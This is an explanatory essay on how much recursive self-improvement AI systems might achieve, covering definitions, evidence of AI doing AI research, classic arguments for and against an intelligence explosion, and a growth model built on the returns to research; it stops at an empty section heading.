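# How Much Recursive Self-Improvement Is Possible in AI Systems, and Why the Size Is Unknown

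## What recursive self-improvement is and how its size is measured

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself or its successors, and the improved systems continue the process. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the phrase in the 2000s, as an extension of a 1965 argument by the mathematician I. J. Good. It remained a specialist term until AI companies began to hand parts of their own research to their models. According to the explainer *RSI Is the New AGI*, the term spread across social media in June 2026 when Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which described how much of the company's development work its Claude models now do.

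There is plenty of evidence that AI does some of the work of building AI. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much improvement this could produce, partly because "how much" can mean several things. Telling these meanings apart takes some knowledge of how a model is built.

### How developers make and improve a language model

Nearly all of the current discussion concerns large language models, programs such as Claude or OpenAI's GPT series that produce text by predicting what comes next. Each is built around a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, starting with a long stage called pretraining, in which the developer runs the network on an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions.

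A pretrained network can continue any text but does not reliably do what a user wants, so developers train it further in a second stage called post-training. Some of this training uses examples of requests with good answers, and some uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. The training procedure then strengthens the patterns of text that led to success. In the sceptical essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) credits this method with several of the past year's gains in coding and mathematics.

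Developers then put the finished model inside a scaffold, ordinary program code that gives it tools, memory and instructions. If the scaffold lets the model open files, run commands and look at the results, the model can work through a long task by itself. This combination of model and scaffold is called an agent.

A developer who wants a better system can spend more computation on training, find better algorithms, gather better data or write a better scaffold. Computation is the easiest of these to measure because it is a count of arithmetic operations. The usual measure for algorithms is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's result with a third of the computation, efficiency has tripled. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model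 from 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year.

Effective compute is training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A company with ten times the computation and three times the efficiency has thirty times the effective compute. Multiplying them assumes that the two are interchangeable, which is only roughly true, because some algorithmic advances help mainly in very large training runs. Data fits this measure less well. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most of what people count as algorithmic progress is really progress in data.

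Finding better methods uses computing power too. Researchers use much more computing power to test ideas, called experiment compute, than for the final training of released models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs made up only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024.

### Where AI already does the work

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University, divides the labour at an AI company between two jobs. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, fix bugs and assemble datasets. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas should get computing power.

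AI entered AI development through engineering work. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Models also do much of the work on training data, including filtering it and grading answers that people once had to grade. One company employee told the workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself.

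The scientists' half is less settled. Anthropic reported that Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing what to aim for. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (late November 2026) describes a similar division, in which AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. This division is changing fast, at least by the companies' own accounts. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

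These figures are shares of work, which don't tell us how much faster development goes. A company could hand over 80% of its coding to AI and finish its next model only slightly sooner if coding wasn't the bottleneck.

### Three loops

People use the phrase for at least three different arrangements, which differ in what changes from one turn to the next.

In a scaffold loop, a program rewrites its own scaffold. The model proposes a change to its instructions or tools, and the program tries the new version on a set of test tasks. The program keeps the new version if the score goes up, then starts again from there. The model's weights stay the same, and each round takes little compute because it involves no training.

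In a weights loop, a model changes its own weights or the data that shape them. It might write practice problems, attempt them, keep the attempts that pass an automatic check, and train on those. The improved version then writes harder problems. The loop depends on the check. Salvaggio quotes a technical paper that says any such loop assumes some signal can stand in for human judgement. Passing tests is a good signal for a computer program, but it is much harder to say what signal would show whether a research direction is worth a year's work.

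In a research loop, AI agents do the job of an AI company's staff. They study past results, think of a new training method, write the code, run the experiments and settle on a recipe. The company uses that recipe to train the next model, which then takes over the research. Each turn of the loop is slow and expensive because it includes training a new model, but it can change everything at once, including the algorithms, the data and the scaffold. The agents can also use the other two loops as tools.

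Most of the current debate is about the research loop, which Anthropic and AISI describe and Cunningham and colleagues model. Experiments with self-editing scaffolds are far easier to run but provide only indirect evidence about this loop. The word "self" fits the research loop only loosely, because the model that does the research is different from the model that improves, and both depend on a lot of human staff and hardware. Salvaggio asks what the "self" is supposed to be.

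All three of these are software loops. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes the software loop from two others, one in which AI improves chip technology and one in which it expands chip production. Cunningham and colleagues add a financial loop, in which better models earn more money, which buys more chips. An estimate of the total gain therefore depends on which loops it counts. Claiming a tenfold gain from software on a fixed stock of chips is much stronger than claiming a tenfold gain while the number of chips also grows.

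### What people mean by the phrase

In its broadest sense, recursive self-improvement means any technology contributing to its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this could cover almost every technology in human history. For example, engineers have long used computers to design computers. In a narrower everyday sense, the term means AI systems helping to train their successors. The programmer Simon Willison uses it this way as the heading for a series of posts (Willison, 2026).

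People use the term "recursive self-improvement" for different things. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was seeing signs of AI helping to speed up AI research, and called this process recursive self-improvement. In June, Anthropic reserved the term for an AI system capable of designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and added that "we are not there yet". Whether recursive self-improvement was already under way at Anthropic therefore depended on the definition, not on any disagreement about the facts. AISI uses the stricter definition, in which no human intervention is needed.

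Recursive self-improvement, as defined at the start of this section, means that AI improves AI systems and the improved systems continue the process, with or without people in the loop. This definition suits a question about size better than one that requires full automation. Full automation is a yes-or-no condition, and large gains could come before it is met, while the gains after it could be small. The definition used here excludes a one-off improvement that doesn't contribute to further ones, and it treats the degree of automation as another thing to measure.

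Self-sustaining acceleration is progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. An intelligence explosion is very fast growth in AI capability driven by AI improving AI; GovAI uses the term for years of progress compressed into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use it in the strict mathematical sense of growth without limit in finite time. No real machine can grow that way, so the strict sense describes a curve in a model, which stops matching reality once something outside the model limits growth. Cunningham and colleagues stress that fully automating AI research guarantees neither self-sustaining acceleration nor an intelligence explosion.

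### Four quantities inside "how much"

The question of how much recursive self-improvement is possible can mean any of four things: the initial speedup, the trend after that (whether progress keeps accelerating or slows down), the ceiling (how far the process goes before a limit stops it) and the duration (how long it takes to reach that limit).

**The initial speedup** can mean either researcher uplift or progress speedup, which people often confuse. Researcher uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was about four times the output without AI, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Progress speedup is the current rate of capability gain divided by the rate before AI contributed much to AI research. According to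 Salvaggio, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in the past year as they would earlier have risen in two years, a progress speedup of about two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

The two numbers need not match. Suppose a project's time is split equally between people's work and waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the people four times faster but not the experiments, the project takes 62.5% as long as before, so it runs 1.6 times faster. Engineers call this effect Amdahl's law.

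Measuring a progress speedup also requires a scale for capability. The most common is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmark scores into one. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. A point has no everyday meaning, but Cunningham and colleagues estimate that ten times the training computation is associated with a gain of about 15 points. Because there is no agreed meaning for "twice as capable", many estimates of the total gain use effective compute instead.

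**The trend** depends on how strongly each improvement helps to produce the next. Economists measure this kind of effect with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If 1% more researchers, with the same chips, produce 0.5% more improvements a month, the elasticity is 0.5. Growth models combine several elasticities into a threshold between progress that dies out and progress that accelerates. Two of the most important numbers in these models are the returns to research (r) and the elasticity of substitution (σ).

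The trend can change partway. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one component of the work until little room for improvement remains in that component. If the low-level routines that run on a chip already reach 50% of the chip's potential, improving them can at most double efficiency.

Two invented examples illustrate **the ceiling and the duration**. Both processes begin with a 50% gain. In one, each later gain is half the previous one (50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on), while in the other every round brings a 50% gain.

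| Rounds completed | Total with halving gains | Total with steady 50% gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 1.9 times | 2.3 times |
| 5 | 2.3 times | 7.6 times |
| 10 | 2.4 times | 58 times |
| 20 | 2.4 times | 3,325 times |

If the first round of improvement gains 50% and each later gain is half the one before, the total approaches a limit of about 2.4 times the starting level. If every round gains 50%, the total grows without limit. The two patterns are identical after one round, so a company that has just measured a 50% improvement cannot tell from that measurement which one it will follow. Toner and colleagues report a real disagreement of this kind. In both the "explosion" and the "fizzle" scenarios they sketch, AI automates a growing share of the research. The scenarios differ in whether that research then produces enough to keep capabilities compounding.

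The table doesn't show how long each round takes. If every round takes a year, the steady process doubles about every 20 months, which is fast but not accelerating. If each round takes half as long as the last (twelve months, then six, then three), infinitely many rounds fit into two years, and that is an intelligence explosion in the strict sense. If each round takes twice as long as the last, the same steady gains take 31 years to reach 7.6 times the starting level. If each round of the table's halving process took a week, nearly all of its small total gain would arrive within five weeks.

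Real progress isn't divided into clearly marked rounds, and the outside inputs grow over time. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff at the leading companies has been growing two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold a year. Some of any acceleration people observe comes from that growth and would have happened without any loop.

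## General arguments that some gain is likely, and why they give no number

People argued about recursive self-improvement for decades before any machine could contribute to AI research. They reasoned from what designing a machine involves and from older processes such as evolution and economic growth. They made a good case that AI working on AI would produce some gain, but estimating the size of that gain is much harder.

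### Good's argument, step by step

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, splits the argument into premises, so that a critic has to reject a specific one. He argues that people will build human-level AI, that human-level AI will lead to AI+, a system more intelligent than the smartest person, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, a system as far beyond the smartest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

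The step from human-level AI to AI+ requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to get more intelligent ones. Having children isn't extendible, because getting better at reproduction doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain neuron by neuron may not be either, because a more accurate copy is only more like the original. Machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's language models come from machine learning, so this premise seems fairly safe for them. A critic who denies it would have to hold that human intelligence happens to be at the limit of what is possible, or of what people can build.

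In Chalmers's argument, AI+ leads to AI++ through a series of systems that each design the next. The first AI+ is more intelligent than its human designers by some margin, and each later system exceeds the one before it by at least the same margin. If the margin is 10% and AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, the series needs 49 generations. The argument works only if an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. Chalmers also describes an alternative in which each gain is half the one before. If the first gain is 10%, the total gain levels off at about 21%.

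Chalmers gives little evidence for the thesis. He writes that the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects that this is a single data point, that it comes from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that Turing's design ability may have been far above average anyway. Thorstad is right, because one early success isn't enough to establish whether the same ratio would hold for 49 generations.

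Chalmers also concedes that the conclusion depends on how intelligence is measured, since an argument that works on one scale will fail if the scale is suitably changed. He suggests dropping general intelligence and looking for any ability that helps a system build successors with more of the same ability. His example is programming, and he notes that the process could in principle start below human level. This version fits current practice well, because AI companies already use models to write much of their code. It doesn't settle whether better programming brings better judgement about what to research, and Chalmers calls the link between such abilities a substantive open question.

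### Why some gain is likely

The basic argument for a gain assumes only that an AI system can do the work of today's AI researchers, not that it is superintelligent. A company could copy such a system, with everything it has learned, onto as many chips as the company can afford. Each human researcher has to learn the field from the beginning, which takes decades.

The system might also think much faster. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second and carry signals at less than a millionth of the speed of light. He infers that physics permits thinking at least a million times faster than ours. At a million times our speed, a year of thought would take 31 seconds. The argument concerns physical limits, and nobody knows how to build a system that fast.

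People are still improving AI software every year, so these systems have plenty to work on. Yudkowsky argues that it would be an odd coincidence if further improvements became much harder to find just as AI took over the search. A system as good as today's researchers should therefore find at least some of the improvements they would have found, and many fast copies of it should find them sooner.

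This argument is persuasive, but "sooner" could mean a month sooner. It shows that AI can find at least one more improvement. A large total gain requires a long series of improvements, each of which helps enough in finding the next.

Yudkowsky's case for a large gain rests on what he calls returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking ability a system gains by using its thinking to improve itself. People have never been able to reinvest in this way. Brains of essentially the same design produced farming, science and computers, and none of those inventions gave their inventors larger or faster brains. An AI could use its gains to improve its own hardware and algorithms directly. Yudkowsky also thinks human brains are far from the best possible design, given that most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. He therefore expects AI's growth to be much steeper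 than the growth in human history. But because this kind of reinvestment would be new, there is no past case in which anyone could have measured the returns.

### Where "unquestionably" fails

Good compared the new designer's ability with the old designer's, but he also needed to compare it with the difficulty of the new problem. The first ultraintelligent machine has to improve on a human design, while its successor has to improve on a machine's design, in which the easiest improvements have already been made. If the problem gets harder faster than the designers get better, progress slows down, even though every machine is a better designer than the one that built it.

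Suppose that each redesign doubles the speed at which the machine does research, and that the first redesign takes 12 months. The time for later ones depends on how quickly the work grows:

| Work needed, compared with the previous redesign | 2nd redesign | 4th redesign | 10th redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 9 months | 5 months | 4 weeks |
| 2 times as much | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
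| 3 times as much | 18 months | 3.4 years | 38 years |

Good's premises hold in every row, since each machine designs better than its predecessor and then builds a better one. If each redesign takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, an unlimited number of redesigns fits into four years, but if the work triples each time, the tenth redesign alone takes most of a human career. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't determine which row is right. Growth models use a parameter, the returns to research, to describe how the designers' improvement compares with the growth in work.

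Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* describes a hypothetical economy that advances in steps, each needing twice as many inventors as the last. The human population grows at 0.7% a year however far the economy has advanced, but a larger economy can build more robot inventors. Clancy assumes their number grows tenfold at each step, which outpaces the need for inventors, so progress speeds up. The twofold and tenfold figures are both assumptions, and if they were swapped, progress would become very slow.

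The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the race as a ratio in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Thorstad presents it:

rate of change of intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Suppose that once AI does most of the designing, optimization power grows in proportion to the AI's intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, the rate of change is proportional to I, so intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the two cancel and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the rate is proportional to I², and intelligence becomes infinite in finite time. In Bostrom's version of this last case, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level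 at 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Bostrom cites Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as evidence of falling recalcitrance, his term for how hard a system is to improve. If capacity keeps doubling under constant effort, he argues, each added unit of capacity must be getting easier to achieve. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, citing a study by Bloom and colleagues which found that sustaining Moore's law took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

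This reply is weaker than it looks, because recalcitrance is effort per unit of improvement. At one doubling every two years, chips were gaining transistors about three million times faster at the end of that period than at the start. Effort rose only eighteenfold, so each added transistor took far less work. Thorstad's better argument is that transistors aren't intelligence. Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. So recalcitrance fell if we count transistors, but it may well have risen if we count something closer to intelligence. Bostrom's ratio can't produce a forecast until someone decides which unit to use.

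### Objections to a large gain

François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky, who works at the research institute MIRI, answered him passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). In the passages Yudkowsky quotes, Chollet ties intelligence to a body, an upbringing and a culture. Chollet wrote that a human brain placed in an octopus might not survive for long, that children who grow up in the wild never acquire language, and that people with exceptionally high IQs don't have exceptional power over the world. He compared improving only the brain to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt, which doesn't increase the factory's output.

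Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, a proof that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he "got profoundly annoyed" by this use of a trivial result. The real world is full of regularities, and a system only has to do well on problems that have them.

Yudkowsky's best reply is that the same argument would rule out humans' advantage over chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also depend on their bodies and surroundings, yet humans became far more capable. He adds the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself and passed all human knowledge of the game in three days. This is a good answer to the claim that self-improvement is impossible, but it is a poor guide to how fast self-improvement would be. Go offers unlimited practice with a clear winner every time, while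 a new training method may need weeks of costly experiments before anyone knows whether it works.

The exchange between Yudkowsky and Chollet comes close to a number only once. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster while their computers stay the same speed, and suggests that progress might speed up by only a factor of 50. If the elasticity of progress with respect to thinking speed is constant, that guess implies an elasticity of about 0.57. An elasticity of 0.3 would give an eightfold speedup. Yudkowsky doesn't derive the factor of 50, and nothing in Chollet's argument supports a factor of eight. They agree that better brains alone bring a less than proportionate gain, but neither has evidence for how much less.

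The economist Robin Hanson objects that innovation consists mostly of small contributions spread across an economy. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as saying that growth has been fairly steady because individual innovations are tiny compared with the world economy. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces a passage with fifteen reasons to doubt that one small team's AI could outgrow the rest of the world within months. Hanson writes that high-level architecture has made only a modest difference in 60 years of AI research, and that brains are like cities, in which "a mass of capable detail" matters more than the overall plan. He also denies that a few geniuses produce most research progress. The passage moves through its reasons very quickly, and Muehlhauser agreed with a commenter that the works Hanson cites are less conclusive than his wording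 suggests.

In a later passage quoted in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson adds that technologies rarely advance in big jumps, improve abilities across the board, or stay secret inside one project for long. A sudden takeover by one AI would need all three at once.

One reply to Hanson is that a company running thousands of AI researchers can produce the mass of small improvements itself, without needing a genius. Yudkowsky replies that better minds matter more than additional ones, since no number of chimpanzees could match one person's intellectual output. Hanson's objection, however, is more about where the gain happens than how big it is. He rejects the idea of a runaway project in one laboratory but thinks the world economy could eventually double every few months or faster, compared with about every fifteen years now. Doubling every three months means growing sixteenfold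 in a year.

Thorstad's objection applies wherever the research happens. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with AI won't remove it. He also expects bottlenecks because, by Amdahl's law, the steps that AI can't speed up limit how much faster the whole process can go.

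Thorstad is probably right that ideas will keep getting harder to find. But to know how fast the work in the table grows, we also need to know how quickly ideas get harder to find, and AI adds researchers to do that work. He grants that falling research productivity may not be a severe obstacle to going "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

The claim Thorstad disputes is also very strong. It says that growth in intelligence will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He counts a doubling every two years as too slow for an explosion, yet that rate gives a thousandfold increase in twenty years. A reader could accept everything he says about explosions and still expect a tenfold gain, or a much larger one spread over decades.

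### Evolution, chess and economic growth

With no direct evidence, both sides turned to analogies. Yudkowsky takes human evolution as a sign of large returns. Natural selection didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving the brain doesn't seem to have become exponentially harder. Human brains are also about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but the difference in ability is far more than fourfold.

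Hanson infers less from human evolution because he thinks human brains differ only modestly from those of other primates, and that people pulled ahead mainly by sharing culture, which grows rapidly once a species crosses some threshold. Crossing a threshold brings a large gain, but only once. A language model trained on human writing starts with much of that gain, and we can't tell from the fossil record whether there is a further threshold.

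Evidence from population growth is no easier to interpret than evidence from brains. In the essay *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky questions whether the hundredfold growth in population that came with farming led to a hundredfold increase in useful thinking. The same question applies to whether a million copies of an AI would do the work of a million researchers. Throughout this history, natural selection was also improving brains from the outside, rather than brains redesigning themselves.

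**Chess programs** also give conflicting evidence. Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, suggesting small returns. Yudkowsky points to the gains from better software. IBM's Deep Blue was rated around 2,700 and used 11.8 billion operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion, so better algorithms had added about 500 points with a fifth of the computing power.

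Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for every one the weaker player scores. Each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten. Linear growth in rating is therefore exponential growth in the odds against a fixed opponent, which is a practical case of Chalmers's problem about rescaling. People also wrote Deep Rybka without any help from Deep Blue, so the chess record shows how much room there was for better software but doesn't include a self-improvement loop.

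**Economic growth** contains a feedback loop, since richer societies can afford more research. Chollet wrote that self-improving systems tend in practice to progress linearly or level off. Yudkowsky answered that world economic output refutes this, because it has grown exponentially. Hanson looks further back and finds a few abrupt shifts to faster growth, most recently with farming and then industry, and he projects another.

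The same history also supports a small gain. Growth has depended on ever more people and capital, so it is weak evidence of what software could do on a fixed stock of chips. Yudkowsky himself cites an estimate that one measure of American productivity growth fell from 0.75% a year before the 1970s to 0.25% afterwards, even though there were many more scientists. Thorstad warns against extrapolating any accelerating curve. World population once seemed to be growing hyperbolically, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026, but its growth has been slowing for decades.

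Yudkowsky listed about a dozen such cases and concluded that they follow no single law. He calls arguing over which case AI most resembles "reference class tennis" and would rather model the causes. Moore's law describes what human engineers achieved, so he sees no reason for it to keep the same pace once the engineers are machines. Hanson distrusts causal models built on quantities that nobody has observed, such as the underlying difficulty of making a better chip, and prefers to extend measured trends. Their debate fills a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky conceded that his side of it yielded only "vague qualitative predictions".

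Yudkowsky illustrated what a real prediction would require with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from layers of uranium and graphite in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. It grows if k is above one and dies out if k is below one. Fermi calculated in advance that the reaction would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers. When he let it run, k was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. A small share of the neutrons came out after a delay, and without that delay the same k would have meant doubling every tenth of a second. Fermi could calculate all this because physicists had already studied how neutrons behave in uranium. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that nobody understood nearly as well how hard it is to improve an AI's algorithms, and any estimate of k for AI research would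 require that knowledge.

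## A growth model of AI improving AI

Economists have a model of research in which one number, the returns to research (r), plays nearly the same part as Fermi's k. Progress speeds up if r is above one and slows down if r is below one. The model was first developed to explain how whole economies grow, and adapting it to AI requires only the rules for multiplying and dividing powers.

### The equation for human researchers

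Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, set out to correct a false prediction. Many growth models of the time implied that an economy with more researchers would grow faster, so doubling the research workforce would raise the growth rate permanently. The record of the industrialised economies contradicted this. Jones therefore changed the equation for how research produces new ideas. Applied to AI, it reads:

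rate of improvement in A = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and L is research effort, which for now means the number of human researchers. A constant in front of the right-hand side would only change the units, so it can be left out.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a month. Researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results, so λ is probably lower. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses 0.6, so doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of improvement by about half.

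The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate of A = L^λ ÷ A^β

If β is zero, the same team achieves the same percentage improvement every year. If β is 0.5, the team's growth rate halves each time efficiency quadruples, for example from 40% a year to 20%. If β were negative, each discovery would make the next one easier. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that β is well above zero in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

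When β is above zero, a team of constant size makes slower and slower percentage progress. Keeping the growth rate constant requires L^λ to rise as fast as A^β. Suppose L doubles, so that L^λ rises by a factor of 2^λ. For A^β to rise by the same factor, A itself must rise by a factor of 2^(λ/β), which means that it doubles λ/β times. This ratio is r:

r = λ ÷ β

For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, then r is 2. If research effort doubles every two years, efficiency doubles every year. The usual definition of r refers to cumulative effort, but when effort grows at a steady rate, the cumulative total doubles as often as effort itself.

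This explains Jones's main result, that long-run growth depends on population growth. An economy needs a growing number of researchers to keep improving at the same rate, and that number can't grow faster than the population forever.

### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs.

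In this situation research effort is proportional to efficiency. With suitable units, L equals A, and the growth equation becomes:

growth rate of A = A^λ ÷ A^β = A^(λ−β)

The equation no longer includes the number of people. Growth from here depends on whether λ or β is larger or, equivalently, whether r is above or below 1.

If r is below 1, the exponent λ−β is negative, so the growth rate falls as A rises and each doubling takes longer than the last. Progress never stops, whereas a nuclear reaction with k below one dies out.

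If r is exactly 1, the exponent is zero, so the growth rate stays constant and every doubling takes equally long. It would be a remarkable coincidence for r to be exactly 1, but Forethought suggests that people might keep progress near this path by adding restrictions when it seems too fast and lifting them when it seems too slow, as they did with lockdowns during the COVID pandemic.

If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, and each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took. In this model, that self-sustaining acceleration leads to an intelligence explosion in the strict sense.

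Cunningham and colleagues derive the same threshold by adding up feedback loops. A 1% rise in efficiency changes the rate of improvement by (1−β)% directly, because of how earlier discoveries affect later ones, and adds another λ% by increasing AI research. Progress accelerates if the total, 1−β+λ, is greater than 1, which means λ is greater than β.

### How long ten doublings take

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Suppose that λ is 1, so β equals 1/r, and that the first doubling takes one month. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand, and twenty by about a million.

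| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 2.5 months | 2.5 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 months | 8.3 months |
| 1 | the same | 10 months | 20 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 2.1 years | 14 years |
| 0.4 | 2.83 times | about 1,500 years | about 49 million years |

Forethought uses the range from 0.4 to 3.6 in its simulations, with 1.2 as the central value, after adjusting an estimate from the history of image-recognition research. Efficiency rises a thousandfold in under three months at the top of the range, while the same gain takes roughly 1,500 years at the bottom.

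A modest error in r greatly changes the predicted pace of improvement. Values of 1.2 and 0.8 are close by the standards of economic measurement, but a millionfold gain takes eight months if r is 1.2 and fourteen years if it is 0.8. The difference would not be obvious at the start. The second doubling would take about 27 days if r were 1.2 and 36 days if it were 0.8, and an unusually good or bad month of research could easily hide that nine-day gap.

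Progress can be fast at first even when r is below 1. Forethought gives an example with r = 0.7, again with a first doubling of one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency rises about thirtyfold in less than a year. Forethought's rough guess is that this is similar to the current yearly gain from better software and more hardware combined. Such a year could matter a great deal even though progress slows throughout it.

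The extreme figures in the table also depend heavily on setting λ = 1. The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and λ determines how sharply. Forethought's central value for λ, the exponent on research effort, is only 0.3, because researchers crowd each other and a fixed stock of chips limits their experiments. With that value and the same first doubling, a thousandfold gain takes 5.6 months if r is 3.6, 8.6 months if r is 1.2, and 4.9 years if r is 0.4. The last case takes about 1,500 years when λ = 1. The gap widens again for larger gains, with a millionfold gain taking about seven months at r = 3.6 and 116 years at r = 0.4.

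The one-month first doubling is also an assumption. If it took six months, every time in the table would be six times longer. The returns to research describe the trend after AI takes over, so estimating the initial speedup requires other evidence.

### Earlier models of this kind

Cunningham and colleagues trace the economics of recursive self-improvement to two works. The older is *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* by Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017). Charles Jones, who developed the 1995 equation, is one of the three. They asked what would happen if machines replaced people in every research task. In their model the machines are capital, like factories, and an economy can buy more of them as it gets richer. Better ideas make the economy richer, so research effort grows along with the stock of ideas.

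That mechanism differs from running more copies of an AI on the same chips, but the mathematics is nearly the same. Aghion and colleagues explain their result with a simplified equation in which the rate of improvement is A^(1+φ). This is the equation for AI research with φ (phi) in place of λ−β. If φ is above zero, A becomes infinite after a time of 1/(φ × A₀^φ), where A₀ is its starting value. Under the assumptions behind the table, that takes about nine months if r is 1.2.

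They also separate two kinds of explosion. In one, growth rates keep rising without limit, but output is finite on every date. This can happen if machines take over all the work of producing goods while ideas keep improving at a steady rate. In the other, output becomes infinite on a particular date, which can happen if machines take over the production of ideas. Popular writers call both a technological "singularity", though only the second matches the strict definition of an intelligence explosion.

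The other founding work is *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) by Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. It treats AI capability as rising continuously with training computation and with work on better algorithms. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a program Epoch wrote that lets readers run the model with their own parameters. The model includes research on chips, growing spending on computation and a period in which AI does only part of the work. It is more realistic than a single equation, but users must supply values for many more quantities, most of which nobody has measured well.

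### What the simple model assumes

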